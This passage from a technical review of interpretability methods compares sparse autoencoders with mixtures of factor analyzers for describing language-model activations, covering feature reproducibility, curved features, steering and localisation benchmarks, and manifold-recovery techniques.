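In several models, the features that mattered most were the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one from the reconstruction. The table shows how many of the top 50 recurred in another run, for TopK SAEs and for SAEs that penalise the sum of the entries:

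| Model | Variance in first component | Shared, TopK | Shared, sum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

A TopK SAE can reconstruct the dominant first component with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel each other in other directions. Both solutions have the same loss, so which one the SAE learns depends on the random seed. Removing one of the cancelling features leaves the others only partly cancelled, which makes the removed feature look important. A penalty on the sum of the entries favours the single feature because its sum is smaller. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred across seeds rose from 6.4%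 to 94.9%, while sparsity and accuracy hardly changed.

This largely stabilizes the top of the ranking, but much of the rest of the dictionary still varies between runs. The instability may be less serious for groups of features. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the subspaces spanned by SAE features mostly recur even when the individual features don't.

Changing the dictionary size also changes the features. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For selected layers, McDougall and colleagues offer four dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 to a million, and three targets for the number of active features (10, 50 and 150). The activations don't determine which of the twelve resulting descriptions to use.

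### A human study of neurons and learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find learned directions easier to understand than neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 completed the study successfully. Each participant judged either neurons or learned directions, but not both. In each trial, the participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine.

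In the first experiment, people could often answer from the subject of the images alone, for instance by noticing that only the contrasting images showed monkeys. The second and third experiments used contrasting images with similar subjects:

| Experiment | Network | Correct, neurons | Correct, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Second | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
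| Third | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Participants would be right half the time by guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, their 85.1% accuracy with learned directions means that they recognised it in about 70% of trials. The same calculation gives 52% for neurons, where accuracy was 76.2%. Accuracy with learned directions also rose in deeper layers, whereas the trend for neurons wasn't statistically significant.

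Colin and colleagues found these directions with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rather than an SAE, partly because SAE training is sensitive to its settings. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations for those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Ten directions fitted to a narrow set of images may well be easier to recognise than thousands fitted to a whole layer. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly removed the clues from the images' subjects. The study gives good evidence against using single neurons, but it doesn't test SAEs or compare NMF with PCA.

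### Curved features in a linear decoder

An SAE's decoder is linear, so the reconstructions from any fixed set of active directions lie in a flat space. The SAE can follow a curve only by switching between sets.

If a layer contained only the circle (cos θ, sin θ), an SAE could represent it in at least two ways. With a decoder bias of (−1, −1), it could use one direction along each axis, with activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ. This reconstruction is exact, but like PCA it uses two numbers for one angle. The SAE could also place n directions evenly around the circle and activate only the nearest. The largest error is sin(π/n), which is 0.38 for eight directions and first falls below 0.1 at 32. Each direction would look like a separate feature that responds to one part of the circle.

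Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the first solution *capture* and the second *shattering*. In a third case, *dilution*, many overlapping features respond to the curve and no small group of them accounts for it. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 coordinates on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. Capture worked best with about four active coordinates. Fewer led to shattering and more led to dilution. The sparsity setting can therefore determine whether a curved feature appears as one small group or as many unrelated features.

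They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B activations from 500 million tokens, with 64 to 256 active features. For known curves, including years, temperatures and days of the week, they added SAE features one at a time and measured how much of the curve's variance the group explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the number of linear dimensions the curve occupied, which indicates dilution. For years, most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so recurred every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who inspected one of these features would have little reason to suspect a continuous curve.

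The model appears to use such curves. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for one value, such as Wednesday, to the average for the next, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, approximate curved structure with many small flat pieces. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model that Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described in 1996. Each region r has a centre μᵣ and a matrix Wᵣ, whose q columns are the main directions of variation around that centre. The model's density is

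p(x) = Σᵣ πᵣ N(x; μᵣ, WᵣWᵣᵀ + Ψ),

where N(x; μ, C) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance C, and πᵣ is the weight of region r. The diagonal matrix Ψ holds a noise variance for each of the d numbers and is the same for every region.

To transform an activation vector, the program computes the probability ρᵣ that it came from each region,

ρᵣ = πᵣ N(x; μᵣ, WᵣWᵣᵀ + Ψ) / p(x),

and its local coordinates

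zᵣ = (I + WᵣᵀΨ⁻¹Wᵣ)⁻¹ WᵣᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μᵣ).

The approximate inverse is

x̂ = Σᵣ ρᵣ(μᵣ + Wᵣzᵣ).

When one region has nearly all the probability, the reconstruction is just that region's centre plus a local offset.

Eight regions with one direction each can approximate the unit circle with a largest error of about 0.05, if each region's centre is at the mean of its arc and the noise is small. An SAE with eight directions, one active at a time, has a largest error of 0.38, although both methods encode each point as one of eight options plus one number.

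An SAE needs fewer components than an MFA when an activation combines several independent features. For ten independent circles, each divided into eight arcs, an SAE could use 80 directions, with ten active at a time. An MFA with a separate region for every combination of arcs would need 8¹⁰ regions, or about a billion. The MFA's local directions can capture some, but not all, of this variation.

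#### Fitting 32,000 regions

Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs for two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region. They fitted each one as follows:

1. Run K-means on 4 million activations to find the starting centres. K-means assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
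2. Give every region equal weight, start the local directions at random, and set every noise variance to 1.
3. Use gradient descent on 100 million activations to minimise the average of −log p(x).

For R regions, the model has R[(q + 1)d + 1] + d parameters. With 32,000 regions and d = 4,096, that is 1.44 billion parameters, which take up 5.8 GB. A full covariance matrix for every region would instead require about 270 billion numbers. One pass over 100 million activations takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, or perhaps a day on one graphics processor. The activations would fill 1.6 TB, but the program can process them in batches.

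Fitting this many regions requires a very large sample. A hundred million activations provide about 3,100 per region, but a million would provide only 31, too few to estimate ten directions reliably. With a million activations, about 1,000 regions would be more realistic.

#### What the regions contain

Some regions covered one word in different contexts, such as "National", while others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Moving an activation towards the centre of the film region promoted words for genres in general, while moving it along individual local directions favoured fantasy, television or detective stories. Related regions often lay close together. A language model classified 61% of 670 regions as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% as sharing a theme with all three.

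Shafran and colleagues compared mean squared reconstruction error with that of publicly available SAEs:

| Layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

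The paper describes the SAEs as more accurate in every setting, but its figures show this in only two of the four layers once the MFA has 32,000 regions. The large difference in Llama's layer 8 may come from massive activations, because an MFA can give the huge first-token vectors their own region. The comparison doesn't include how much the loss rises when the reconstructions are put back into the model, so it isn't clear which method preserves the model's behaviour better.

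### Localisation and steering

Localisation tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. The researcher copies selected components from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Shafran and colleagues used two sets of tasks from an existing benchmark. RAVEL covers facts such as a place's continent or language, and MCQA covers the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. They selected the components with a trained mask called DBM.

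| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM alone | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
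| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and PCA on seven. DAS, which uses labelled examples to learn directions for each task, did better than the MFA on six.

These scores are weak evidence for the large MFAs, because Shafran and colleagues trained separate, much smaller ones on the benchmark's own training data. These smaller MFAs had 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA. Their training gave them an advantage over the SAEs, which had to describe a layer in general. It is also unclear how much the regions helped. A single factor analyzer, without regions, matched the mixture on RAVEL. It scored only about 35% on MCQA, but it had no more directions than one region of the mixture. PCA, which doesn't use regions either, scored over 74% in both models.

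For steering, Shafran and colleagues did use the large MFAs. They moved each activation part of the way towards a region's centre,

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμᵣ,

and had another language model rate the generated text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's theme. For the SAEs, they added a multiple of one feature's direction. They tried 15 strengths for each region or feature and kept the best result.

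The MFA's median score was about twice the SAE's in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. The MFA scored higher because its text matched the theme better, though that text was usually slightly less fluent. Using more regions didn't consistently help, and describing the topic in the prompt worked better than either method.

In a preliminary test on one Gemma layer, 100 randomly chosen MFA regions averaged a steering score of 0.24 and 100 randomly chosen SAE features averaged 0.195, on a scale from 0 to 2. These scores are low in absolute terms, so many of the regions and features steered the model poorly.

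### Scale, inverse and settings

The table compares Delisle and Tan's SAE design with the largest MFA, both at d = 4,096:

| | SAE | MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in total | 16,384 | 352,000 |
| Active for one vector | 64 | 11, if one region dominates |
| Weights | 134 million | 1.44 billion |
| Settings the user chooses | dictionary size, sparsity, type of penalty | number of regions, local directions per region, starting centres |

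Both methods scale to very large samples, can transform new vectors, and have an inverse that accepts edited coordinates. An SAE's decoder accepts any combination of features, including combinations that the network never produces. The MFA gives more guidance on which edits are reasonable, because its local coordinates should follow a standard normal distribution. A value of 1 is therefore ordinary, while a value of 10 would take the activation far outside the region. The MFA also assigns a low density to a vector unlike anything in its training sample, whereas a UMAP map wouldn't show that the vector is unusual. The MFA still assigns such a vector to a region, and Shafran and colleagues warn that its reconstruction may be poor.

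Neither method describes a whole layer with a few coordinates. An MFA with 32,000 regions gives each activation about eleven numbers, but the first local coordinate in one region is unrelated to the first local coordinate in another.

The settings remain a problem for both methods. Rotating the local directions within an MFA region leaves the density unchanged, so only the flat space they span is well defined. The result also depends on where the centres start. After training, the average distance between centres was 72 when they started from random values, 108 from K-means and 144 from randomly chosen activations. Users can at least compare different numbers of regions by the density each model assigns to new activations, although the model with the highest density may not have the most understandable regions.

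### Recovering manifolds from activations and SAE features

If an SAE has split a curve over many features, a researcher can try to reassemble it. Joshua Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays by grouping features whose directions were similar, and UMAP maps of dictionary directions rely on the same idea. But features for different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 when feature i is active and to −1 otherwise, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

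p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ).

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature is active. After allowing for all the other features, Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A negative value can also show that two features are related. Features for Monday and Tuesday, for example, may rarely be active together because they cover different parts of the same circle.

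Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping features, using nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising model and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the groups most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. The test was small, but the simpler measure may be enough in practice. A full Ising model also takes a lot of computation to fit, because a dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs.

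Applied to an entire SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the method found, without labels, groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They call the method a workaround because features that respond to several unrelated things blur the groups.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), by Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis, changes the autoencoder itself, using coordinates that are products of linear functions of the activation. A sum of two such coordinates can measure x₁² + x₂², which is the same everywhere on a circle, so it can detect the circle whatever the angle. Dooms and Gauderis find groups of interacting coordinates from the trained weights, without running more text through the model. Some groups had curved structure, but most concepts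 still looked linear, with one or a few directions standing out from a cloud of values near zero.

Supervised multidimensional scaling tests whether activations form a shape that the researcher proposes, such as a line or a circle. It fits a linear projection to make the distances between activations match the distances between their labels on that shape. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) applies the method to three language models with 2 to 3 billion weights and checks the fit on activations not used for fitting. Shuffling the labels made the fit much worse, so the method doesn't impose the proposed shape on any data. However, it needs labels for the property being studied and can only choose among the shapes the researcher proposes.
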